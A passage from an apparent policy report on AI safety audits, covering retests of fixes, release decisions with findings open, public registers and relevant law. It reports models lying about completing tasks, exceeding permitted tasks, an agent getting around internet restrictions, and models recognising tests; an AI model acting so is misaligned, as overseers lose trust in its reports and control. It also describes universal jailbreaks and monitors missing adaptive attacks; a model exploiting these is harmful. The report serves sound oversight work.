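- a specific cause for the delay that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen
- the day on which it will finish
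- records showing that the interim restriction is working

A developer has a reasonable case for an extension if a reviewer who accepted the job withdraws a week before starting, but not if managers moved the recruitment team to another project. A three-week extension would add 2.7 units to the cost in the calculation, which is tolerable once. A second extension would teach the developer that the date is negotiable, so after the first, the tighter restriction should apply even if the developer has a good excuse. This may occasionally be unfair to a conscientious developer, but the restriction lasts only until the repair is finished and someone independent has checked it.

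The consequence should also take effect automatically. The developer can program the tighter restriction before launch so that it switches on when the deadline passes, and the auditor can test that it does. The auditor's favourable statement can expire on the same date, just as a conditional status expires in the US defence department's certification scheme. A manager who wants to ignore the deadline would then have to switch off a working safeguard and leave a record of doing so.

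## Checking fixes and deciding on release with findings open

A release gate or deadline is met once the developer has fixed the finding. If the developer's engineers decide whether a fix worked, even the strictest gate depends on their opinion of their own work, so the contract should name who retests each fix and what result counts as a pass.

### A retest in five steps

Finding A in the fictional audit is the bypass of the safeguard against biological misuse. In the original tests, 9 of 40 attempts got past the filter on launch candidate 3.

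The auditor tries to reproduce the failure on launch candidate 3 before judging any repair. If the bypass no longer works there, something other than the repair has changed. Perhaps the developer has blocked the testers' accounts, in which case a later clean result would not show that the repair works. Suppose 12 of the 40 attempts succeed this time. The difference of three from the first round could easily be luck, and the testers have also had some practice since then.

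The developer then applies the fix, here a retrained filter, and hands over launch candidate 4 with a list of every change. The auditor must confirm that this is the full configuration customers will get, because testing the model alone can give the wrong answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), expert testers could get the model itself to give dangerous biological help, but a separate monitoring system recognised the serious cases, and the final configuration blocked them.

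Next, the testers repeat the 40 attempts on launch candidate 4 and add variants that the engineers have never seen. The old attempts show whether the engineers fixed what the auditor reported, and the new ones help show whether they fixed the cause. The auditor should keep the new attempts secret until the developer has delivered the fix.

The fourth step is to look for new faults. A stricter filter may refuse a nurse's question about vaccines, and changes that make a model more helpful can weaken its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model wrongly refused far fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5 (1.1% of the test set, down from 8.3%), but its rate of safe answers to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. The auditor therefore needs to test harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and should repeat a sample of the audit's other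 safety tests.

Finally, the auditor records who ran each test, who judged the answers, and on which version.

### "The developer says it is fixed"

The last step matters because readers easily confuse a developer's statement with an auditor's. OpenAI writes that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported attacks on GPT-5.6. That is the right sequence, but when a company does all three itself, nobody independent has confirmed the fix. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether independent auditors verified that earlier findings were resolved. A status field in each finding's record can show whether this was done.

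| Status | What has happened | Treatment at release |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | The developer has changed nothing that affects the finding | Open |
| Partial fix | The problem is smaller, but some attempts still succeed | Open |
| Developer reports a fix | The developer's staff have tested the change, and nobody independent has | Open |
| Auditor confirmed the fix | The auditor retested a named version and it met the agreed standard | Closed for that version |

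Some developers will find the third row harsh, because their engineers usually tell the truth and know the system better than any outside auditor. But engineers tend to test for the fault they think they repaired, and if they misunderstood it, their test will be based on the same misunderstanding. They may also be testing a different version from the one on sale. A developer can move out of the third row by giving the auditor access for a few days.

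If the developer later changes anything that could affect the fix, the finding goes back to the third row until the auditor has rechecked the fix.

### How much 40 clean attempts prove

Before the fix, 12 of 40 attempts (30%) on launch candidate 3 succeeded. Suppose none of the same 40 succeeds on launch candidate 4. If the fix had done nothing and the true rate were still 30%, the chance of all 40 failing would be 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million, so the fix clearly had some effect.

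It is much harder to show that the fix did enough. Let p be the remaining chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

A bypass that still worked about 7% of the time would have a 5% chance of never succeeding in the retest. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 attempts without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is 0.05 or less (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1).

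| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as much work, which soon becomes impractical if biologists have to judge the answers. Two testers who each make 20 attempts a day need seven and a half working days for 299 attempts, more than the single retest week in the ten-week calendar.

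Even a 1% attack success rate is not very low for a product with two million customers. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. A success rate from a retest therefore means little unless the auditor also says how many attempts an attacker could make before the developer noticed.

### Attackers who adapt

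The formula treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers can use what they learn about the filter from a refusal in their next attempt. Once an attempt works, they can often repeat it and share it with others. The success rate may be near zero for ten hours and near 100% afterwards, so an average of the two doesn't describe either period.

Forty attempts can also provide less evidence than they appear to. If the testers tried five small variations on each of eight ideas, and variations on the same idea succeed or fail together, the forty attempts amount to eight trials. If none of the eight succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 31%.

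OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 show that a clean result against one known attack can prove little about others. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks, which bypass safeguards for many different prohibited requests. With the best one it found, the model could still complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After further repairs the figure was 0%, though OpenAI limits that result to "this attack". The UK's AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, with repairs in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate those AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

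AISI's speed probably overstates the danger from an ordinary criminal. Its testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitoring system's reasoning and live feedback on what the system flagged. But there are many criminals, and they can spend weeks on an attack. OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber cases, and an attacker who adapts will look for requests like the 19.4% it missed.

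The gate on finding A stays shut until independent testers can no longer get meaningful help. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. If that is right, testers with unlimited time would always find one and the gate would never open. The contract should therefore define how much effort the safeguard has to withstand. The original testers needed 14 hours for their first success. The two sides might agree that four new specialists must each fail for 35 hours. That makes 140 hours in all, ten times as long, and fits into one working week.

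The specialists should be free to change their approach as they learn, since they are imitating people who do the same. If successes arrived at a constant rate, 140 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the average time to a success is at least 47 hours. They don't, so this is only a rough guide, but "nobody got through in 140 expert hours" is more informative than "0 of 40" and harder for the developer to train for.

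The auditor should also count how often the developer's monitoring would have flagged the testers. A bypass is much less useful to an attacker if developing it takes hundreds of flagged attempts and the attacker's account would be closed after ten. For finding A, monitoring raised no alarm within 48 hours about any of the original nine successes, so the developer can't rely on monitoring until it also passes a retest.

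Fixes meant to change a model's behaviour are also harder to check because the model may recognise the test. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deception before release and found explicit signs of such recognition in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. A developer that retrains a model on the auditor's scenarios could make recognition more likely, which is another reason to retest with new scenarios.

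### Who checked the fixes at OpenAI

In July 2025 the US institute, CAISI, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the vulnerabilities immediately, and according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed them within one business day.

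That is admirably fast, but OpenAI doesn't mention any retest by CAISI, so the status on the public evidence is "developer reports a fix". CAISI was also apparently testing a product already on the market, so a release gate would not have protected the first users. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but further analysis showed that they could, so a severity grade given on the first day would have been too low.

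The UK institute, AISI, came much closer to a proper retest that year. From May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met roughly once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its monitoring systems.

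AISI could judge the overall result because the people who found the weaknesses also tested the improved safeguards. According to OpenAI, AISI considered them substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. This is good evidence for repeated rounds of testing, but it doesn't show that AISI confirmed each fix separately, and OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the improvements.

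Nearly all of these details come from the developers whose products had the problems. UK AISI and NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, each published a statement welcoming the collaboration but referred readers to the developers' posts for details. With little effort, each institute could have published a short note on which fixes it had retested, which is the main thing readers need to know.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a release with a serious finding unconfirmed. The stakes were fairly high because, in AISI's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop customers from using such abilities. With six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that defeated them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI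 had supplied.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI tried to check the final safeguards but couldn't verify that they worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI published the system card with the model on 23 April 2026, so the model launched without that confirmation.

According to OpenAI, outside experts also tested the safeguards in separate campaigns, and the final configuration blocked every serious cyber attack that those campaigns had found and verified. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI said it remained committed to working with AISI.

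The campaigns are evidence that the final safeguards were better than earlier ones, but OpenAI doesn't claim that the campaigns included AISI's jailbreak. Blocking the attacks that one group found is only weak evidence that the safeguards would block an attack that another group found. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for the repair and that nothing obliged the company to listen to its evaluators. It also conceded that the new safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and account bans add some protection.

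Both sides could be right about the safeguards, but waiting seems the better choice. The original attack took six hours to develop, and repeating a known attack is usually much quicker. Once AISI had a correct version, it could probably have told OpenAI within a day or two whether the attack still worked, and a few more days would have allowed a search for variants. This kind of finding can justify much longer delays. Auditors can also guard against the same accident by asking for the release configuration early and checking it with a few harmless requests whose results they already know.

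According to CNA, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA also reported that OpenAI had told them about fixes for its production safeguards, but they had not verified those fixes.

### Four ways to proceed

When the release date arrives and a finding is still open, the developer can delay, restrict the release, accept the risk, or cancel.

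| Decision | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A fix or retest is likely to be ready within a known time | The developer moves the date once and then launches regardless |
| Restricted release | The danger comes from a function or group of users that the developer can separate from the rest | Users find a way around the restriction, or it quietly becomes permanent |
| Release with risk acceptance | The possible harm is limited and the developer can compensate for it | The person who accepts the risk bears little of it |
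| Cancellation | Nobody knows how to fix the problem in this model, or the fix would cost more than a new model | Engineers carry the same fault into the next model |

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened and tested its protections. It then judged them sufficient under its own framework. The delay was sensible, but OpenAI itself decided that it was needed and when to end it.

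Restrictions can be precise. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber functions for people and organisations it has vetted. Other customers still get most of the product, and they can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. OpenAI says the safeguards on its flagship version block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, but acknowledges that they get in the way of some harmless users.

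A restriction needs its own retest. If the developer in the fictional audit can't repair the biology filter, it could block the whole subject and release the rest of the assistant. The auditor would then have to attack the block with the same 140 hours of effort, because finding A remains unresolved if users can talk their way around the block. The release gate also doesn't allow the developer to accept the risk of this finding.

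The developer has more choice about Finding B, the slow review of misuse reports. It can launch with its temporary limit on bulk messages while it trains more reviewers, provided that somebody takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

### Accepting a risk in writing

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to proceed while a finding remains open. The name matters because a committee can approve a release without any member feeling responsible for it. It also matters that the person admits the finding is open. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-5.5's safeguards were sufficient, which is different from saying "AISI could not confirm this repair, and I have decided that we should launch anyway". A person asked to sign the second statement would probably think harder about waiting.

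For a major finding, the signer should be the chief executive or another executive with the power to stop the launch. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has an incentive to approve it, and a safety manager who can't delay the product would be taking the blame for somebody else's decision. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that machine-learning leads and risk officers approve plans for fixing findings. They are well placed to judge whether a plan will work, but a more senior executive should decide whether to expose the public to the problem in the meantime.

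The head of safety should add an opinion in their own words, whether or not they agree. The board committee that receives the audit report should see the record before launch. For a minor finding, the head of the responsible department could sign alone, because a chief executive who had to sign dozens of forms would soon stop reading them.

The auditor shouldn't sign the acceptance, because approving the decision would give the auditor a reason to defend it later, when the developer most needs an honest retest. The auditor can separately confirm that the record describes the finding correctly.

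The record for finding B might look like this.

| What the record contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding, grade and status | Finding B, major, partial fix: half of the new reviewers have started work |
| Version and users | Launch candidate 4, for all customers |
| Who checked what | The auditor confirmed the delays and tested the limit on bulk messages. Nobody independent has measured the effect of the new reviewers |
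| Remaining risk | About a 2.4% chance of a serious fraud over six weeks, with the limit in place |
| Who bears it | Mainly the people who would lose money, whom the developer promises to compensate |
| Alternatives considered | A six-week delay, rejected because the limit removes most of the risk at a third of the cost |
| Restriction | New customers can't send messages in bulk |
| Expiry | The calendar date of the repair deadline |
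| What ends the acceptance early | A serious fraud, a failure of the limit, or a growing backlog |
| Objections | The head of safety's opinion, unedited |
| Decision | The chief executive's name, signature and date |

The 2.4% is the illustrative 2% weekly chance of serious harm, cut by 80% and added up over six weeks. The number is rough, but writing it down lets the board ask where it came from and lets the next auditor compare it with what happened. The row on alternatives stops the developer from presenting the launch as the only option. If the record says only that management "considered the risk and found it acceptable", nobody can later tell whether management thought about the risk at all.

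The signer should complete the record before the launch, because a record written after an accident will tend to describe the decision the signer wishes they had made. Acceptance of a gap also shouldn't pass automatically to the next model, which may be more capable and make the same gap more dangerous.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the internal veto

Cancellations over safety are rare, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The decision followed the company's own tests, not an outside audit. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

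According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This trade-off would explain why there was no quick repair, since a filter that blocks a few bad answers can't easily correct how a model pursues its goals. Mint also notes that a different model caused the training incident of 20 September, in which an agent got around its internet restrictions. The two events came close together, but OpenAI attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 to that model's own test results.

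The case is good evidence that a developer can stop a commercially important release without an outsider forcing it to. Internal checks can also come earlier. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that can block a model even from internal use.

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that internal tests are enough. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the names of those evaluations are not public. Without the names or a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models would have failed too. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so shelving a successor may have been easier than shelving its only strong product would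 have been. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of incidents that summer.

An earlier outside result shows why the pass mark matters. Before GPT-5.5 was released, Apollo found that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published the figure and released the model. There were reasons to treat the result as less serious, since Apollo saw no deception in its other tests of covert behaviour and no sign of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April despite its inaccurate reports about its own work, and the same kind of problem contributed to stopping the release of GPT-6.1 in September. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standards.

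A pass mark that depends on the previous model can also let small declines add up to a large one, because each version can pass while being slightly worse than the last. A developer can avoid this by writing down a fixed limit for each important behaviour before it tests the model, and giving these limits to its auditor. The auditor could then check the results against them, including for models that the developer decided to release.

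## Publishing open findings and acting when they are ignored

A developer can grade its findings, retest its fixes and sign off on the remaining risks without telling anyone outside the company. Customers then can't tell whether a developer held back a model over a critical finding or launched it without fixing the problem. A public register of findings would let them tell, and would give the auditor a way to respond when a deadline passes and the developer has done nothing.

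### The register and its entry for finding A

The register is a web page with an entry for each finding. Each entry needs an identifier, a severity grade, the date the auditor confirmed the finding, its status, the deadline, any interim restriction, and whether someone independent has verified the fix. The auditor or a third party should host the page, because a developer could take down a page it hosted itself. Closed entries should stay on the page, and a finding that reappears in the next model should keep its identifier so that readers can tell the problem is not new.

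The table shows finding A from the fictional audit, the bypass of the safeguard against biological misuse. The developer has already announced the model, and the auditor has just begun retesting launch candidate 4.

| Field | Public entry on 6 April 2027 | What stays in the restricted record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and subject | 2027-01-A, safeguard against biological misuse | How the testers got past the filter |
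| Severity | Critical | The success rate and the hours the testers needed |
| Date confirmed | 1 March 2027 | The transcripts |
| Status | Developer reports a fix | The likely cause and the changes to the filter |
| Deadline | None: the model stays unreleased until a retest passes | |
| Interim restriction | No access for customers or selected partners | The names of the engineers who still have access |
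| Fix verified? | No, the retest began on 5 April | The new attempts the testers are making |

The last field deliberately repeats part of the status, for readers in a hurry.

The release gate protects customers while the register entry is open, so the entry is mainly useful later. If the retest passes, the register will show that the developer waited for it. If the developer launches without a passing retest, anyone can see that the product is on sale with a critical finding still open.

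An entry about an unannounced model would reveal a commercial secret. The auditor could withhold the entry until someone outside the company gets access to the model, then publish it with its original dates. The delay should be no more than, say, 90 days, because the company's own staff may already be using the model.

### What to withhold while a finding is exploitable

The auditor should withhold anything that would save an attacker work, including the method and some facts that look harmless. An attacker who reads "Nine of 40 attempts succeeded" learns that it is worth trying again after a failure, and one who reads "gaps in the filter's training examples" learns where to look. If the product is already on sale, the auditor may also have to describe the subject of the finding more vaguely, for example as "misuse safeguard".

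Attackers probably assume that every model has some weakness, so they learn little when a vague entry confirms that one exists, as Project Zero's announcements do for software flaws.

After the auditor confirms the fix, it can publish the success rates before and after, and the hours the testers spent. It should wait longer to publish the method, which may still work on other companies' models, and warn those companies privately first. It should never publish the transcripts for finding A, because instructions for making a biological weapon are just as dangerous after the filter is repaired.

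Readers may suspect that someone will soften the restricted record before it comes out. The auditor can make any such change detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the complete document that changes if even one word does. A regulator who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text. The document should include a long random number so that outsiders can't work out the text by checking guesses against the code.

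### Immediate, delayed and summary publication

| Method | Main benefit | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with details | Customers can protect themselves at once | Attackers learn the details too, and the auditor may have made a mistake | Errors in public documents, such as finding C |
| Delayed, with details | The developer has time to make the fix | Customers use the product without knowing about the problem | The evidence behind critical and major findings |
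| Summary only | It gives attackers almost nothing | Readers can't tell which problems remain open | Minor findings |

The register combines all three. The auditor lists critical and major findings as soon as it confirms them and adds the details later. For minor findings, it gives only the number still open. With summaries alone, a developer could too easily make its record look better than it is. For example, a developer that fixed ten minor findings and ignored one major finding could truthfully say that it had fixed 91% of its findings.

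The contract's publication deadline should apply to all delayed details except those that could help someone cause mass casualties. For those, the auditor should rely on the release gate instead.

### Escalating a missed deadline

If the developer misses the deadline for finding B, the slow review of misuse reports, it loses bulk messaging and the auditor's favourable statement. It might accept both losses. The contract therefore needs further steps, each on a fixed day, so that the auditor doesn't have to choose between its client and the public.

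| Days late | Step | What the agreement must contain | How the developer could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor writes to the responsible executive | A named executive and a deputy | Leave the post empty, or claim that the fix is finished |
| 5 | The auditor writes to the board committee | Direct access to the committee, and a written reply within ten days | Have managers filter the letter, or postpone the meeting |
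| 15 | The auditor issues a public notice | Advance consent to publish agreed facts | Claim that the facts are confidential, or end the contract |
| 30 | The auditor withdraws its statement | The auditor's sole right to withdraw it, and the developer's duty to stop quoting it | Start a dispute, or keep quoting the statement |
| 31 | The auditor notifies customers, insurers or authorities | A list of recipients and permission to contact them | Withhold the customer list |

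Withdrawal is more serious than a lapse. A developer can restore a lapsed statement by passing the retest, but after a withdrawal the developer needs a new audit, and the auditor tells readers to stop relying on the old one.

The simplest way for a developer to block the sequence is to end the contract on day 14. The auditor's right to publish should therefore survive termination, and the register should record that the developer ended the audit with finding B open. A developer that claims to have finished the fix should have to submit it for a retest within a few days, and the sequence should continue if the retest fails. If the two sides have agreed on a fast arbitrator, a dispute should delay a step only when the arbitrator orders a delay.

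Customers can subscribe to the register, which removes the need for a customer list. Reporting to authorities is harder because an auditor usually signs a confidentiality agreement. A new Illinois AI law protects employees who report certain dangers to the state, but its protections don't mention outside auditors. The contract should therefore state that nothing in it prevents the auditor from reporting a serious danger or a suspected breach of the law.

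Thirty-one days is too long for finding A. If the developer released the model through the gate, the auditor should take all five steps on the same day.

### Reputation and the 2023 White House commitments

A developer that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment only if somebody notices. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on outside testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 signatories had kept them. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

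The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had had only five months to meet its commitments. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

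These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. A company that kept its promise still scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate document. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so the commitment on weights suited them poorly. But a company could raise its score by describing its work well, because the researchers didn't use outside reports. The study also can't show whether companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

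The results are therefore good evidence that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months. A register would record the goal, the evidence required and the company's progress for each finding.

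### Buyers, insurers, contracts and false claims

A large buyer can give a developer a more direct reason to meet its repair deadlines. A hospital chain could require the developer to fix major findings about the assistant on time, and suspend payment if it doesn't. Brundage and colleagues want especially strict audit requirements for AI that governments buy for health and defence. The threat works best before the buyer depends on the product. A hospital that has built its records system around the assistant will be reluctant to switch it off over a repair that is three weeks late.

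Insurance can make a developer pay for risks it would otherwise leave to others. In the earlier calculation for finding B, the restriction on bulk messages cut the expected harm from 12 units to 2.4. If the developer had to compensate the victims and an insurer covered those payments, a premium based on expected losses would be 9.6 units higher without the restriction. The restriction costs the developer 3 units, so accepting it would save the developer 6.6 units overall.

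This works only if the law makes the developer liable, the policy covers AI risks, and the insurer knows about the finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI-related risks. (Two of the paper's co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit.) Insurance is much less useful for finding A, because insurers have no past claims to base a price on and mass casualties could cost far more than any policy would pay.

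An auditor can sue a developer that misses a deadline in their contract, but it may struggle to show that it lost any money. The contract could set a sum that the developer owes for each week of delay. It could also let customers enforce the deadline, since they have more to lose.

A public authority may be better able to enforce a promise than either. California's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement on security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, states that the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

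Companies can also be liable for false claims about safety. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, accusing the company of misrepresenting how safe and reliable its products are (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). A court has yet to decide these allegations. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but relies on "information and belief" for everything else. Outsiders often can't prove what a company knew, even when they can easily prove what it said. A dated register entry would help them prove what it knew, which is a good reason for the public to want a register and for a developer's lawyers to oppose it.

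### What the law requires

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Outside audit | Correcting findings | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Every year, for large frontier developers | No duty or date for individual findings | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
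| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026, with criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary | No duty | Approved auditors report on their own methods |
| California AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026, with registration from 1 January 2029 | Voluntary, but auditors must register | No general duty | The auditor reports to the company |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developers must reduce systemic risks, with no date for each finding | Reports to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where necessary |

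Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. An independent auditor then checks whether they have substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

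The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, but an open finding can lead to a civil penalty if it shows that the developer broke its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the framework included the 24-hour limit on reviewing misuse reports, the attorney general could use the audit report on finding B as evidence in a case. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered, so a large developer might prefer to pay it, or to write an undemanding framework in the first place.

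The audits are annual, and the Act does not require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model. At the current pace, a developer could release three major models between audits. The developer can also redact trade secrets and security details, even from the copy it sends the attorney general, though it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. Akerman, a law firm, compares the approach with securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

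The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that said it had fixed finding A while its own tests still failed could break the law. It would face less legal risk if it left the finding out of its marketing, so the ban works best alongside a duty to publish findings.

California leaves audits voluntary. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate qualified auditors, called independent verification organizations. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the harm occurred, unless the injured person proved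 otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but it could also have protected a developer whose auditor had missed the problem.

The companion law is meant to improve the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry where people can report misconduct. From 2029, unregistered auditors can't audit compliance with state law. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove those who break the rules.

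Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study independent verification organizations, and that a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire licensed ones.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree not to proceed with a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each developer makes that judgment itself.

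The European Commission can intervene after that. Since August 2026 it has been able to examine a model, demand that the developer reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer's offer to reduce a risk legally binding, which could include a voluntary promise about an open finding.

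Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a rule for open findings. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the Act's audits, which cover very large online platforms and search engines. A platform whose audit isn't fully positive has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the decision and describe any alternative measures, and it must later publish the report. An AI audit contract could copy this "fix or explain" rule almost word for word, but it needs stronger rules for critical findings.

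### Does publicity drive developers away?

Critics of a public register say that few developers would volunteer to give journalists, competitors and opposing lawyers a list of their unfixed problems. Supporters reply that outsiders learn nothing from a secret audit. Both claims are partly right.

A public register of open findings is much less useful to buyers if developers can choose what appears on it. Suppose developers launch 100 audited products, 20 of which have a serious unfixed problem, and auditors detect 16 of the 20. If the results stay secret, a buyer of an audited product faces a 20% chance of a serious problem. If the register lists all 16 findings, only four of the 84 unlisted products have a serious problem, or about 5%. If developers can keep half of the findings off the register, 12 of the 92 unlisted products have one, or about 13%.

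Now suppose that publicity drives 20 products out of the scheme, and that ten of them have serious problems. Auditors would have found about eight of those problems, and the developers might have fixed some, so the departures reduce safety. But buyers can see which products are missing from the register, and half of those have a serious problem. Some developers will come back if buyers avoid the missing products. Otherwise, publicity does little except shrink the scheme.

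Judging by the public agreements, developers seem willing to accept more publicity than critics claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed not to suppress some assessors' findings merely because they are unfavourable. But both accepted these terms after serious incidents and under political pressure. A report at the end of an assessment is also easier to accept than a running list of overdue fixes. The Bangladesh Accord published such a list, but factories that refused to cooperate risked losing their main customers.

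A workable compromise is to let a developer keep a learning audit confidential as long as it doesn't mention the audit in marketing, sales or evidence to lawmakers. If the developer wants a statement to show customers, it has to accept the register. Critical findings that put the public at risk need an exception to this confidentiality, because people outside the company may need to protect themselves even if the developer never advertises the audit.

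Large developers will soon be less able to keep audit findings secret. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. A confidential audit in 2027 would suit this purpose. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, whether or not it has fixed anything.
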